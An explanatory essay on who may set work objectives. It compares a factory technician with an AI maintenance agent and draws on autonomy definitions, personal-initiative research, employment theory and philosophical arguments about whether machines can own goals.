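# Who may set a work objective: initiative and agency of human workers and AI agents

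## What does it mean to set oneself a work objective?

A work objective is a result that somebody wants work to bring about, and people later judge the work against it. In most workplaces, objectives come from employers, managers or customers. Workers also start a lot of work that nobody asked for, which organisational psychologists study as personal initiative, and software has begun to do something similar. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps towards an objective, usually by using other software or machines. It can detect a fault, open a repair order and buy the part before anyone notices the problem. Whether the agent has set itself an objective depends on what it chose.

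Suppose a technician at a bottling plant walks past the filling line and hears a bearing starting to fail. Nobody has reported it. She stops the line and repairs the bearing, and that evening she decides that the plant should halve its unplanned stoppages. An AI agent also monitors the line. It reads vibration and temperature sensors, searches the maintenance records, and can open work orders and order spare parts.

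Both work for the same principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf somebody works), which here is the company that owns the plant. The plant manager speaks for the company. Both also have a standing mandate, a lasting general assignment within which they may pick particular tasks without a new instruction. Her mandate is to keep the filling line running, and the agent's is to watch that line and get developing faults repaired. The vibration meter in her toolbox has no mandate and is a tool, a thing that contributes to work only as its user directs.

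### Six levels of choice

The smallest choice is when to start. Suppose the manager had told the technician to replace the bearing some time that day and attached the procedure. She could stop the line at once or wait for the noon changeover, but she would decide nothing else. Even a very simple machine can make this choice. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, points out that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control.

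Choosing a method requires more of the worker or agent. With the line stopped, the technician can regrease the bearing, replace it, or swap the whole motor and repair the old one on the bench. The agent may diagnose the same fault from the vibration pattern or from the repair history of similar motors. bidt sees the new quality of autonomous systems at roughly this level, because they take on tasks so complex that developers cannot program the right behaviour for every situation and so cannot always predict what the systems will do.

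A sub-goal is an intermediate result that a worker pursues only because it serves an objective the worker already has. The storeroom has no bearing of the right size, so the technician takes one from a line that the plant has mothballed. The agent cannot tell from one reading whether the bearing is worn or the sensor is loose, so it has the line slowed for ten minutes and measures again. Nobody listed either step in advance, and either may cost more than the repair. They are still sub-goals, because the worker would have no reason to pursue them without the objective. If the original bearing turns out to be sound, for example, the technician no longer needs the spare.

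The technician could have done all of this on somebody's order, but nobody had reported the bearing. When she took on the repair, she chose a new task, a bounded piece of work, within her standing mandate. Plants that employ maintenance staff count on this everyday form of self-assignment. The agent also assigns itself a task when it opens a work order for a fault that no person has mentioned.

Halving the plant's unplanned stoppages is a new objective outside her mandate, which is only to keep one line running. The new objective covers the whole plant and changes what counts as good work. Getting the line going again in twenty minutes is a success under her original assignment, but under the new objective the stoppage still counts against the target, and she would have done better to replace the bearing a month earlier, while it still ran quietly. The agent would take an equivalent step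 if its mandate was to deal with faults on one line and it began to rearrange cleaning schedules throughout the plant to reduce stoppages.

This boundary depends on how the mandate is worded. If the company had told the technician to do whatever raises the plant's output, reducing stoppages would be a sub-goal of that objective. So behaviour alone doesn't show whether a worker has set a new objective; one also has to know what the principal had already asked for. This is a practical difficulty with AI agents, because if a person writes "improve the plant" in an agent's instructions, almost any target the agent later adopts counts as a sub-goal.

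The widest choice is of the standard by which to judge objectives, such as whether fewer stoppages matter more than a lower energy bill or fewer injuries. The technician may come to think that keeping the line running is not worth the risks of hurried repairs, and so drop her target. An agent that generates fifty candidate targets and ranks them by expected bottles per shift has selected an objective, but whoever settled on bottles per shift chose the standard.

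A manager who finds an unexpected bearing in the delivery bay may say that the agent "acted by itself". He may mean that it placed the order without a prompt, chose the supplier, or decided to hold a spare. He may also mean that, without being asked, it started a programme to prevent stoppages. Only this last meaning involves a new objective.

A worker who has one level of choice does not automatically have the others. Safety rules may fix the technician's method down to the order in which she isolates the switches, while the company invites her to propose targets for the whole plant. Conversely, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, describes a US Department of Defense directive under which "semi-autonomous" weapons may engage only targets that a human operator has selected. Such weapons can still make the narrower choices of means and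 timing themselves.

### Initiative and autonomy

Descriptions of such systems rely mainly on the terms "initiative" and "autonomy", which people often use interchangeably. Initiative is starting work without being told to. Autonomy, in its most useful plain sense, is carrying work through without intervention. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats them as separate design dimensions, which gives four combinations. Autonomy there corresponds to the scope of the task the AI receives, and initiative to whether the AI waits for human input or acts on its own.

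| Cell | Autonomy | Initiative | Example in Weiss | Counterpart in the bottling plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Low | Low | A user asks a chatbot for help with writing a design pattern and sharpens the request prompt by prompt | The technician asks what a squealing bearing usually indicates, then narrows the question |
| Delegation | High | Low | A researcher sets up a chain of agents and tools that extracts metadata from papers and analyses the abstracts | The technician has the agent sort a year of stoppage records by cause overnight |
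| Assistance | Low | High | Agents inside a text editor comment on the claims in a writer's latest changes | The agent flags a rising vibration reading unasked, and leaves the rest to her |
| Co-creation | High | High | Agents code a body of text and propose themes, which the researcher revises | The agent begins an inquiry into recurring faults, carries it through, and brings her a repair plan to revise |

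The middle rows show why one scale is not enough. The overnight sorting job runs for a long time without supervision, but it would never have begun without her request. The vibration warning comes without a request and is over in a second. To restrain its agent, a plant would need one rule for the first case, limiting how far a job may run before somebody checks it, and another for the second, limiting which jobs may start at all.

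Weiss identifies a drawback for each cell. People who delegate tend to disengage from the output, so Weiss recommends that they check at least a sample of it and take back control when it disappoints. Co-creation widens the range of ideas but weakens the human's ownership of the result, so Weiss recommends that the human reassert judgement and intent. Weiss illustrates these design recommendations with sample workflows but does not test them experimentally.

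Weiss also describes AI as changing from a tool into a partner, with agency and responsibility redistributed between people and machines. In the co-creation cell, the AI partner has broad authority and initiates actions. Even so, the researcher in Weiss's example had already decided to carry out a thematic analysis (a search for recurring themes in a body of text), and the agents find themes for it. Weiss confines the four patterns to arrangements in which the human is in control and has already decided to use AI. An agent can therefore move from the least free cell to the one with the most initiative and autonomy, and gain choices of timing, method, sub-goal and task, while a person still sets every objective.

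### Automation and autonomy in ISO/IEC 22989

One influential definition of autonomy concerns the choice of goals. It comes from ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a common vocabulary for the field published by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The standard defines a process or system as automated if, under specified conditions, it "functions without human intervention". A system is autonomous if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight, and heteronomous if it operates under such outside constraint.

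By these definitions, the monitoring agent is automated when it watches the line and opens work orders overnight. It would be autonomous if it could adopt the stoppage rate as its goal instead of fault repair, with nobody able to prevent it. Because the definition includes the word "or", an agent built for the filling line would also qualify if it could extend itself to the boiler house, even if it only looked for faults there. Capability is enough in both cases, so an agent that could change its goal but never did would still be autonomous. This standard is high enough that a technician whose manager can veto her targets would have trouble meeting it.

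The definition fits poorly with others in the same document. ISO/IEC define an AI system as one that produces its outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives", and an AI agent as an automated entity that acts to achieve "its goals". If a system replaced its goal without any oversight, it would no longer be clear that it was working for human-defined objectives. One can reconcile the definitions by supposing that humans set an overall purpose and the system revises the goals that serve it, but then much of what looked like a new goal is a sub-goal.

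bidt raises a related doubt: how far can a system choose its "own" goal, and how does that goal relate to the reasons people had for building it? It also notes that other bodies define autonomy the opposite way. For acatech, the German academy of engineering, an autonomous system reaches a predetermined goal independently and adapts to the situation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the autonomy of unmanned systems as an ability to achieve goals that a human operator, or another system, has assigned. Under either definition the monitoring agent could be fully autonomous and never choose an objective.

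The ISO/IEC wording comes from the first edition, of July 2022, which ISO/IEC still list as the published one. They issued a corrected version in December 2025. The Slovenian adoption of that version, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), has the same entries for AI agent and AI system. A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds terms such as "prompt" and "large language model" but does not change the definition of autonomy. Its European publication is planned for March 2027. According to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Information technology*, work on a second amendment began in October 2025.

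Everyday use of "autonomous" is closer to acatech's than to ISO/IEC's. People call a vacuum cleaner or a warehouse robot autonomous because it runs unattended. In business usage, according to TechTarget's *The push is on to build the autonomous enterprise*, autonomous systems go beyond automation because they can make decisions in response to new information. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) found that most definitions in the literature were minor variations on the ability to operate and make decisions. Such definitions don't specify which decisions, although deciding when to brake is very different from deciding where to go. The ISO classification of self-driving cars avoids this ambiguity by calling its top level "Full Driving Automation". A car at that level drives itself, but the passenger still picks the destination.

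*Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (University of Cape Town, 2025) recommends replacing "autonomy" with "independence" when describing machines, on the ground that autonomy implies self-legislation and moral responsibility. Wheeler, in the chapter "Autonomy" of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, keeps the word but distinguishes a feared superintelligence that generates its own goals from another class of autonomous systems, which he considers arguably the more pressing concern. The simplest way to avoid confusion is to say "sets its own goals" when that is the meaning, and to use "autonomy" for working without intervention.

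### Ability, permission and answerability

Once it is clear which choice is at issue, three questions remain. The first is whether the worker or agent is able to set the objective. Behaviour and tests bear on this, although philosophers of agency dispute whether a machine that produces a target thereby has an objective of its own. The second is whether the people with authority, meaning the recognised right to decide what is to be done, permit the worker or agent to set it. The evidence for this is in job descriptions, instructions and access rights. The third is who is answerable, meaning who must justify the action and bear its consequences, and this is settled by law, contracts and custom.

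The technician is able to set the stoppage target because she knows the machines, can defend the figure of one half from the records, and can work out what reaching it would take. But if the manager reserves plant-wide targets for himself, she lacks permission to set it, however competent she is. The difference between ability and permission can be harder to see with the agent. Its login may let it order parts for every line in the plant, while its instructions limit it to one. An engineer who checks only the login will mistake what the software can do for what the company allows.

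Permission to set an objective can also exist without the ability to do so. The manager could sign a mandate that lets the agent choose any maintenance objective, but if the software only compares sensor readings with fixed thresholds, it has no means of producing one.

A person can be held answerable for a work objective without having the knowledge to set it or the right to refuse it. Suppose a company requires a shift supervisor to countersign an AI agent's work orders. He does not know enough about bearings to set a maintenance objective, and he is not allowed to refuse to sign. When the agent's programme of stoppages uses up the spare-parts budget in March, the owners call him in because his name is on the orders.

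The agent may be in the reverse position. Suppose it can form the objective and the company has expressly allowed it to do so. If its programme then shuts the line for a whole shift, the manager can read the log, look for the reasons the agent recorded, and switch it off. He cannot dock its pay or take it to court. If the technician had run the same programme with the same permission and the same result, she would have to explain herself to him, and her job would be at risk.

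## How do human workers come to set objectives, and how free are they to do so?

In *Personal Initiative*, the organisational psychologists Frese and Fay (2001) define the term as work behaviour that is self-starting, proactive and persistent in the face of obstacles. One of their examples is a blue-collar worker who recognises from the sound of a machine that a fault is developing, and who may change the part before it wears out.

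Their research began in eastern Germany after reunification, where western managers complained that the staff lacked initiative. Eastern employees did show less initiative than western ones, partly because western jobs were more complex and gave people more control over their work.

### Personal initiative

A self-starting worker acts without being told to and without an explicit job requirement. She pursues a goal she set herself, whereas most theories of work performance assume that someone else assigned the goal. The idea need not be hers. In Frese and Fay's running example, the staff of a small company have discussed their poor homepage five times, and after the fifth discussion one employee sets out to replace it without being asked.

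The homepage employee is proactive because she thinks years ahead, and she adds a daily count of visitors so that she will notice early if the page loses its appeal. Parker and Liao (2016) use this focus on the future to exclude knee-jerk reactions to a crisis, which are typically not proactive. The bottling-plant technician is therefore proactive when she replaces a noisy bearing, but not when she runs to a line that has already stopped. Persistence matters because changes rarely work the first time and colleagues dislike giving up their routines. The homepage employee, for example, needs a second plan because her first ideas are too expensive.

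It is hard to say what counts as "self-starting" in jobs that already include initiative. A company pays its chief executive to innovate, so when she does, she may be showing initiative or just doing her job. Frese and Fay judge such cases by "psychological distance", meaning how far an action is from the normal or obvious one. The distance is almost zero when an executive adopts an innovation that trade magazines have discussed for some time. An African entrepreneur who develops a total quality management programme may count as self-starting, but an American who does the same usually does not, because the idea is commonplace in the United States.

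Distance measures how unusual an action is, not the level of choice. In one example, a secretary buys mineral water for a guest speaker. In another, a secretary is unhappy with the agency she has to use to book her boss's travel, so she compares and negotiates with others until she finds a better one. In a third, a chief executive changes the strategy of the whole firm. All three have self-set goals in the theory's sense, but the first has added a small task, the second has changed the method for a task she already had, and only the chief executive has given the organisation a new objective.

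Most self-set goals at work grow out of assigned ones. Employees translate a job description into their own goals and may add to it or revise it, which Frese and Fay call redefinition. In one of their examples, a university may expect a professor to write a research proposal now and then, and she may take this to mean that she should advance her field. In another, a white-collar worker learns that an American company is about to take over his employer. Without being asked, he organises English lessons for his colleagues and persuades his supervisor to let them use some working time for the lessons. He would have had no reason to arrange them without his job.

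### How psychologists measure it, and what it predicts

Frese and Fay measured initiative through interviews rather than supervisor ratings, because supervisors can find people who show a lot of initiative tiring or rebellious and mark them down. The interviewer asked, for example, whether the respondent had looked into a problem at work in the past two years and suggested a solution, and then probed whether this had been part of the job. Similar questions covered further education, which matters in nearly every occupation.

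To measure persistence, the interviewer described a difficulty, such as a colleague whose shoddy work creates extra work for the respondent. The interviewer rejected each solution the respondent proposed and asked for another. The score was the number of these barriers the respondent overcame. Interviewers also rated whether respondents dealt with the problem themselves or passed it to someone else, such as a supervisor. The combined score correlated with ratings by the respondents' spouses.

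Questionnaires in which people described their own personalities were a weaker guide to initiative, correlating with the interview measures at only 0.11 to 0.29. In a longitudinal study of people who lost their jobs, initiative measured in the earlier interviews predicted who would find work again, but the questionnaire did not.

Frese and Fay report that small-business owners who showed more initiative tended to have more successful firms, in both eastern Germany and Uganda. Owners who mainly reacted to competitors and advisers did worse, with standardised regression coefficients of around −0.3 to −0.4. One longitudinal study they report found that a reactive strategy led to poor results, which in turn made owners more reactive. They also report that medium-sized German companies with a climate that favoured initiative tended to be more profitable, and that new processes such as just-in-time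 production raised profits only where that climate was strong.

Much of this evidence is correlational and comes from Frese's own research group. Some of the link with performance also follows from the definition of personal initiative. Frese and Fay count a departure from the prescribed path as initiative only if the person still does the task effectively and pursues a goal that could benefit the organisation and is not meant to harm it. If the homepage employee privately offered the company's new customers a cheaper service after hours, she would be self-starting and could be planning years ahead, but Frese and Fay would not call it personal initiative. Re-employment and business success are better evidence because researchers can observe both without applying the definition.

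The exclusion also limits what the theory can explain about who sets objectives. An employee may choose her own goals, but under the theory they count only if they serve an organisation whose purpose she usually did not choose.

A worker's freedom to choose objectives depends partly on what she has been free to do before. In a study that followed eastern Germans over four waves of interviews, more complex jobs with more control made people more confident in their abilities, more convinced that they could influence events at work, and keener to do so. These attitudes led to more initiative, which in turn led to more complex jobs with more control. Frese and Fay give the example of a secretary who starts as a typist and takes on one task after another until her boss relies on her. Frese, Garst and Fay (2007) developed this side of the theory further, objecting that researchers often treat a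 job's features as outside the worker's influence.

The same loop can also reduce initiative. People who lose control over their work may at first fight to regain it, but if they keep failing, they stop wanting it. When a manager says his staff never propose anything, the cause may be his own management or his predecessor's.

### From a motive to a goal

A worker may have plenty of latitude and still leave things as they are. *Making things happen* (Parker, Bindl and Strauss, 2010) models what motivates people to set and pursue proactive goals, beginning with three motivational states.

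The "can do" state is the worker's belief that the attempt is feasible. It depends on her confidence in her abilities, her sense of control over the situation, and what she expects to risk or give up by trying. Before the technician decides to halve the plant's stoppages, she has to believe that she can find the causes, that the other departments will cooperate, and that failure will not ruin her standing.

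People have a "reason to" act when they are interested in the work itself, value the result, or see it as part of who they are. The technician may be sure she could reorganise the storeroom by colour but see no point in doing it.

The "energised to" state means having active positive feelings such as enthusiasm. Parker and colleagues treat it as separate because someone can have the means and a reason to act and still not start.

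These states prompt the worker to generate a goal and sustain her while she pursues it. She may aim for a better fit between herself and her job, an organisation that runs better internally, or one that is better suited to its market. She may also choose to change either herself or the situation. If the technician learns vibration analysis because her job increasingly needs it, she changes herself to fit the job. Meeting her stoppage target would change the situation by improving how the plant runs. A proposal to switch from glass bottles to cans because customers are abandoning glass would concern the company's place in its market. Few maintenance technicians have the information to develop such a proposal or a forum in which to make it.

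Bindl's doctoral thesis, *Making things happen* (2010), divides the process into four steps. The employee envisions a different future, plans how to reach it, carries out the plan, and learns from the outcome. More distant causes, including personality, knowledge, leadership and job design, influence the whole process. In the model of Parker and colleagues, they do this by raising or lowering the three states.

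In *Fuel of the self-starter* (2012), Bindl, Parker and two colleagues tested the part about energy on 225 call-centre agents. The four steps were distinct, and agents in an enthusiastic, active mood reported more of each. A low, inactive negative mood was also associated with more envisioning, so a dejected agent may see clearly what ought to change, though this is only the first step. The finding complicates the idea that initiative needs a good mood, and it agrees with Frese and Fay's observation that dissatisfaction with a process often prompts people to act.

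### Do people work harder for goals they helped to set?

If helping to choose a goal made people more committed to it, employers would have a practical reason to share the choice. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting experimental results on this question. Latham had found that participation made no substantial difference to commitment or performance, while Erez had found that people performed better when they had discussed a goal in a group and accepted it.

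They settled most of the dispute by running experiments together, with Edwin Locke, another goal researcher, as mediator. In *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, Christopher Castille describes their 1988 paper as apparently the first published "adversarial collaboration" in psychology. The two reviewed each other's studies, then drew up with Locke an initial list of five differences in procedure that might explain the conflict.

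| Difference | Latham's experiments | Erez's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the task | Presented as important, for example real jobs | Tasks that Latham judged less important, such as simulated scheduling |
| Form of participation | One participant with a supervisor or experimenter | Discussion in groups of five or six |
| Instructions | Friendly, with thanks and a remark that the goal was difficult but attainable | A required score and a time limit |
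| Earlier goals | Not part of the contrast | Half the participants first set goals of their own |
| Country | United States and Canada | Israel, a more collectivist society |

They found more candidates as they talked. For instance, Erez had encouraged people about their abilities only in the participative groups, and had told participants to reject goals they disagreed with.

Each researcher designed two experiments, which the other directed and research assistants ran. They then agreed that a "tell and sell" goal, which the experimenter assigns in a supportive way, worked as well as a goal set with the participants. The importance of the task, group discussion and cultural values either had little or no effect or changed people's commitment but not their performance. Much of the apparent benefit of participation had come from comparing it with a curt order. Each of the three published a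 separate commentary with the results, and some disagreement remained, according to SIOP's account.

Latham, Erez and their assistants had already decided that the participants in these experiments would brainstorm or evaluate job descriptions, and how to score their work. Participants could help to decide how high to aim, but they could not reject the task as a waste of time and do something else. The results show that people can commit themselves to somebody else's goal as firmly as to one they helped to set, but provide little evidence about workers who come up with a new objective. It would be hard to design an experiment that did because, as Frese and Fay point out, experiments by their nature restrict people to behaviour that is not self-started.

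Erez found in earlier work that participants who first set a goal entirely for themselves, and were then given another, were less committed than those who had never chosen. The researchers suspected that the first group felt misled, particularly when the new goal was very high. Workers may react similarly when an employer invites proposals and then overrules them, although a laboratory result is only weak evidence for that.

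### What an employee agrees to

An employer can overrule its workers because they accepted its authority when they took the job. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) contrasts this arrangement with a sales contract, in which the parties specify in advance what the seller will supply. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts the employer's authority within an agreed range of acts in return for a wage, and the employer chooses among those acts later. *What Is the Difference between an Employment Contract and a Sales Contract* (2020), a Japanese review of the model, stresses that no exchange takes place at signing and that the worker supplies her labour afterwards, under orders.

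In the model, x is a particular act, X is the range of acts within which the worker will take orders, and w is the wage. The employer's satisfaction is F₁(x) − a₁w, the value of the act minus the cost of the wage. The worker's is F₂(x) + a₂w, where F₂(x) is negative if she dislikes the act. The constants a₁ and a₂ express how much the wage matters to each. Employment suits both sides when the employer does not yet know which act will be most valuable and the worker does not much mind which one she has to do.

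An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the bottling plant will need either a new bearing or a pump overhaul next month, and each is equally likely. The job it needs will be worth 100 to the company, and the other 20. The technician values her effort at 30 for the bearing and 35 for the pump. If she and the company contract today for the bearing alone, its expected value is 60, which leaves 30 after subtracting her effort. If the company can instead choose the job next month, it always gets 100, which leaves an average of 67.5. A suitable wage can divide this larger sum so that both are better off.

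The same reasoning limits the employer's authority. Suppose the job were cleaning the inside of a tank instead of overhauling the pump, and she considered it so dangerous that it would cost her 120. Leaving the choice to the company would then yield an average of only 25, less than the 30 from the fixed contract. Both sides do better if tank cleaning stays outside the agreed range.

The worker in this model makes her only real decision before the work begins, then follows orders within the range. The model doesn't account for a technician who finds her own repairs to do. Actual employers let their staff choose many of their own tasks, if only because, as Frese and Fay note, a supervisor cannot always be there to give orders. A standing mandate formalizes this practice, but the employer keeps the right to direct the work. The plant manager can still tell the technician to leave the bearing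 alone and help load the lorries.

### Planning and doing

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, wanted employers to leave much less to the worker. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) he proposed that managers study each job scientifically and plan every workman's day in advance. Each man would receive written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take, so he would not choose even his method. Taylor did encourage workmen to suggest improvements, but management would test each suggestion and, if it proved better, make it the new standard.

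Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, attacked this scheme in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that because people can imagine a result before they produce it, one person can do the imagining and another the producing. Employers who separate the two gain control over each step of the work and can hire cheaper, less skilled labour. The worker loses the part of the job that made it fully human. Braverman thought the same was happening to clerical staff.

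The eastern German results support him on one point, since workers with little control over their jobs came to show less initiative. Still, the separation is seldom complete. Frese and Fay concede that initiative is often unwelcome on an assembly line, which depends on everybody working the same way, but they also describe a car plant where workers drilling a hole could damage the cables beneath the surface. A worker who thinks of this danger and warns the others is showing initiative, even if he isn't allowed to change the procedure.

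Even employers who ask for initiative do not want all of it. Frese and Fay cite the management scholar Donald Campbell's example of an airline employee who displeased her manager by going to great lengths, and considerable expense, to get a stranded customer to his destination. Campbell calls this the initiative paradox. A company that relies on its employees' initiative will also get some results that it did not expect or want, but if managers respond to those results with reprimands, employees stop taking initiative.

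### Choosing tasks in software teams

Agile software teams develop a product in short cycles and organise much of their own work. Self-assignment is an official practice in these teams, which means developers are supposed to pick their own tasks instead of receiving them from a manager. For *How Agile Teams Make Self-Assignment Work*, Masood, Hoda and Blincoe (2020) interviewed 42 people from 28 agile teams at 23 companies and also used observation. They found that the teams practised self-assignment less regularly than other agile routines, such as the daily meeting, and needed deliberate strategies to make it work.

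Workers' freedom to choose their tasks is also limited. In Scrum, a widely used agile method, a "product owner" sets the goal for the product and ranks the wanted features by priority. The developers decide how to build them and who does what. A programmer may be free to choose between repairing the login page and speeding up the search function, but the product owner has already decided that both are worth doing.

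Most employees probably choose methods and sub-goals every day, and many assign themselves tasks within a standing mandate, but they seldom set the organisation's objectives. Founders and senior executives do that, and the executives need the owners' consent. A fair comparison between human workers and AI agents therefore has to match the level of choice, for example by comparing an agent that opens a work order unprompted with a technician who repairs a bearing without being asked. Comparing humans who set objectives with AI agents that carry them out is misleading, because it compares the people with the most freedom at work with machines in general.

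## Can only a person have an objective of their own?

Suppose the bottling company lets its AI agent choose maintenance objectives for the whole plant, and the agent decides to halve unplanned stoppages. The technician set herself the same target without being asked. The maintenance records might not show which of them chose it. Several traditions in philosophy and psychology nevertheless hold that the target can be the technician's own but not the agent's. Some argue that the agent's goals come from other people, others that it has no needs, and others that it cannot revise the purpose it started with.

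The technician's idea need not be original, any more than the homepage employee's was. The dispute is about what makes the objective her own.

### Goals that come from makers and users

The simplest argument concerns the origin of a machine's goals. *Machine Intentions* describes the intuition behind it: design completely determines what an artefact is for, so the actions of a Mars rover can only extend the agency of the engineers who built it. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, also treats AI as an extension of human agency, while rejecting the view that it is just a tool. The philosopher Elena Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, develops the idea in most detail. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

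1. The results that a machine works towards come from the people who design, train or instruct it.
2. If the machine sets further goals, it does so in order to reach those results, so the further goals are sub-goals.
3. An objective belongs to whoever originally set it.
4. Therefore a machine has no objective of its own.

Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise a warning sign that no programmer listed, and then suggest a helpline. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm as a precaution. The software has worked out for itself how to achieve a result, but it was the designers who wanted people in distress to seek help. Popa accepts that this is minimal agency, a term for any distinct system that acts by itself in its environment according to a goal or norm. She denies only that the goal belongs to the software.

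Animals don't choose to value survival either, and many cannot even represent it. Popa thinks their case is different because biology explains their goals without mentioning anybody's plans. She applies the same test to synthetic organisms. If researchers gave artificial life forms the ability to reproduce because that costs less than building each generation from scratch, the offspring would still serve the research programme.

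One reply is that human goals also come from outside. Evolution made the technician fear injury, her parents taught her to hate waste, and her employer put her in charge of the filling line. If a goal belonged to whoever instilled it, her stoppage target would belong partly to her parents and the company.

Popa can answer the point about evolution, since natural selection has no intentions and so there is nobody else for the goals to belong to. Upbringing is harder for her to explain. Parents may raise a daughter to take over the family bakery, intending her to want it, and at forty she may run it wholeheartedly. Few people would say that the objective was still her parents'. So a goal can become somebody's own even if another person deliberately instilled it.

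The argument also conflates what a thing is for with what it aims at. A farmer keeps a dog to guard the yard, but the dog may mostly want food and company. The two can also differ in trained AI systems, because developers reward certain behaviour without knowing exactly what the system has learned to pursue. Popa discusses a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. She says its designers should have built in a safety norm, which is a sensible approach to her main concern, responsibility. But to predict where the robot will run next, we have to know what it has learned to seek, and its designers' wish to entertain children is a poor guide to that.

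A further condition for owning a goal might be the ability to examine it and give it up. The daughter, for example, can ask herself whether she really wants the bakery, and sell it if she doesn't. Another possible condition is that success or failure matters to the one who pursues the goal. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager (2005) defends a version of this second condition. He accepts that programmers and designers give robots their goals, and that many philosophers therefore refuse to call robots autonomous, but he does not conclude that a robot can never own a goal.

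According to Haselager, a robot's goals are its own when they arise from a continuing effort by its body and control system together to maintain homeostasis, that is, to keep internal conditions such as temperature or energy within the limits the system needs. A robot that regulates its energy level therefore has a goal of its own in this sense, although it is no more free to ignore that goal than people are to stop needing food.

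### Goals that grow out of need

Haselager's condition belongs to an older line of thought that connects goals with the needs of living beings. One of its sources is a passage on work in Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867). Marx wrote that a bee builds cells that would shame many architects, but even the worst architect imagines the structure before he builds it. For Marx, the worker has a purpose from the start and subordinates his will to it. Braverman later based his criticism of Taylor on the same idea.

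Marx's comparison of the architect with the bee does not by itself exclude machines. Software that plans a repair is closer to the architect, because it also represents the finished result before it acts. Soviet psychologists who followed Marx added a condition that machines do not meet.

Alexei Leontiev, one of the founders of activity theory, divided human behaviour into three levels. An activity has a motive, which is an object that meets a need. It consists of actions, each with a conscious goal. People carry out actions through operations, which depend on the conditions. His best-known example is a beater in a primitive hunt. The goal of the beater's action is to frighten the game away from himself, which would make no sense if he were hunting alone. His motive is the food or clothing he will get when others catch the animals.

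Under Leontiev's scheme, the AI agent in the plant performs operations and perhaps actions, such as slowing the line to test a sensor, while the motive belongs to the people who need the line to run. The scheme therefore supports much the same conclusion as Popa's argument, but for a different reason. The agent lacks an objective of its own because it needs nothing that the objective would supply, no matter who set it.

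Oleg Tikhomirov, who studied thinking in chess players, applied this psychology to computers. He argued that human thinking includes forming goals and working out what the problem is, and that both involve needs and emotions. A computer that solves a problem somebody has already formulated does only part of what a thinking person does. Tikhomirov therefore held that computers change which parts of thinking people do themselves, and so reorganise human thought rather than replace it.

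In *Acting with Technology* (2006), Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi revised activity theory for the study of technology and distinguished three kinds of agency. Anything that produces effects has conditional agency, including an icy road that makes a lorry skid. Things and people have delegated agency when they carry out somebody else's intentions. Beings that act on their own biological or cultural needs have need-based agency. The plant's AI agent has the first two kinds. So does the technician when she follows an order, but she also has needs of her own, which can lead her to refuse it or look for another job.

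The biologist Johannes Jaeger makes the strongest recent version of the argument in a paper that describes AI as "algorithmic mimicry". An organism continually makes and repairs its own parts, and it stops existing if it fails to. This is why things can be good or bad for it, and why it can have goals that nobody assigned. An algorithm doesn't make the hardware it runs on, and its developers supply both its target and the setting in which it pursues that target. Jaeger adds that algorithms work on well-defined problems, whereas an organism has to find out what its problems are.

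Taken together, these writers support an argument like this:

1. A result is somebody's own objective only if it matters to them whether they reach it.
2. Things matter only to a being with needs, and only beings that have to keep themselves in existence have needs.
3. Machines do not keep themselves in existence.
4. Therefore machines have no objectives of their own.

Functional accounts of agency reject the claim that only living things can be agents. They define an agent by what it can do, regardless of what it is made of or how it came about. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes five dimensions on which systems can differ: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without going through someone else), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons).

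On Dung's account, a system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it has no such states. Bacteria qualify, and so does a chess program, since its opponent can predict its play by supposing that it is trying to capture her queen.

A more demanding form of goal-directedness involves calculating the value of actions from their expected outcomes. In symbols, the system works out

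EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) · V(s)

for each available action a, where s is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is its probability if the system takes that action, and V(s) is its value. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose the plant's agent detects a vibration. Slowing the line would lose 500 bottles but prevent a stoppage. Keeping it at full speed carries a one-in-ten chance of a stoppage that would lose 8,000 bottles, an expected loss of 800, so the agent slows the line. The manager then tells the agent that a spare line can take over, which reduces the loss from a stoppage to 2,000 bottles. The expected loss at full speed falls to 200, and the agent leaves the line at full speed. A system working from habit would have stored only that slowing down is a good response to vibration, and would keep slowing the line until further experience changed that response. Psychologists test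 for the same difference in animals by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unattractive, and seeing whether the rat still presses.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, act for reasons in this way. As Dung reports the argument, a system that represents the likely results of its actions and their value is responding to facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals. Butlin also points out that such systems learn to accept a small reward now to get a larger total later, so they are sensitive to the value of means as well as ends.

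Dung thinks Butlin has shown only that these systems are goal-directed in the demanding sense. Acting for reasons in the usual philosophical sense may require more. Dung proposes that it would be enough for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He does not require consciousness, though he grants that he may be wrong about that. He also leaves open whether a simpler system could own its reasons.

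A defender of the argument from need will say that the number 8,000 in the agent's calculation is not a loss to the agent. Dung answers that it would be implausible to deny agency to an AI system that matched a human in all its behaviour and functions. Jaeger could accept this and add that self-maintenance is one of those functions. Dung also assumes that artificial agents are conceivable, partly because a theory that excluded them could not describe how AI systems differ from one another. This is a good reason for researchers to use a functional concept of agency, but it doesn't show that needs are irrelevant to ownership of an objective.

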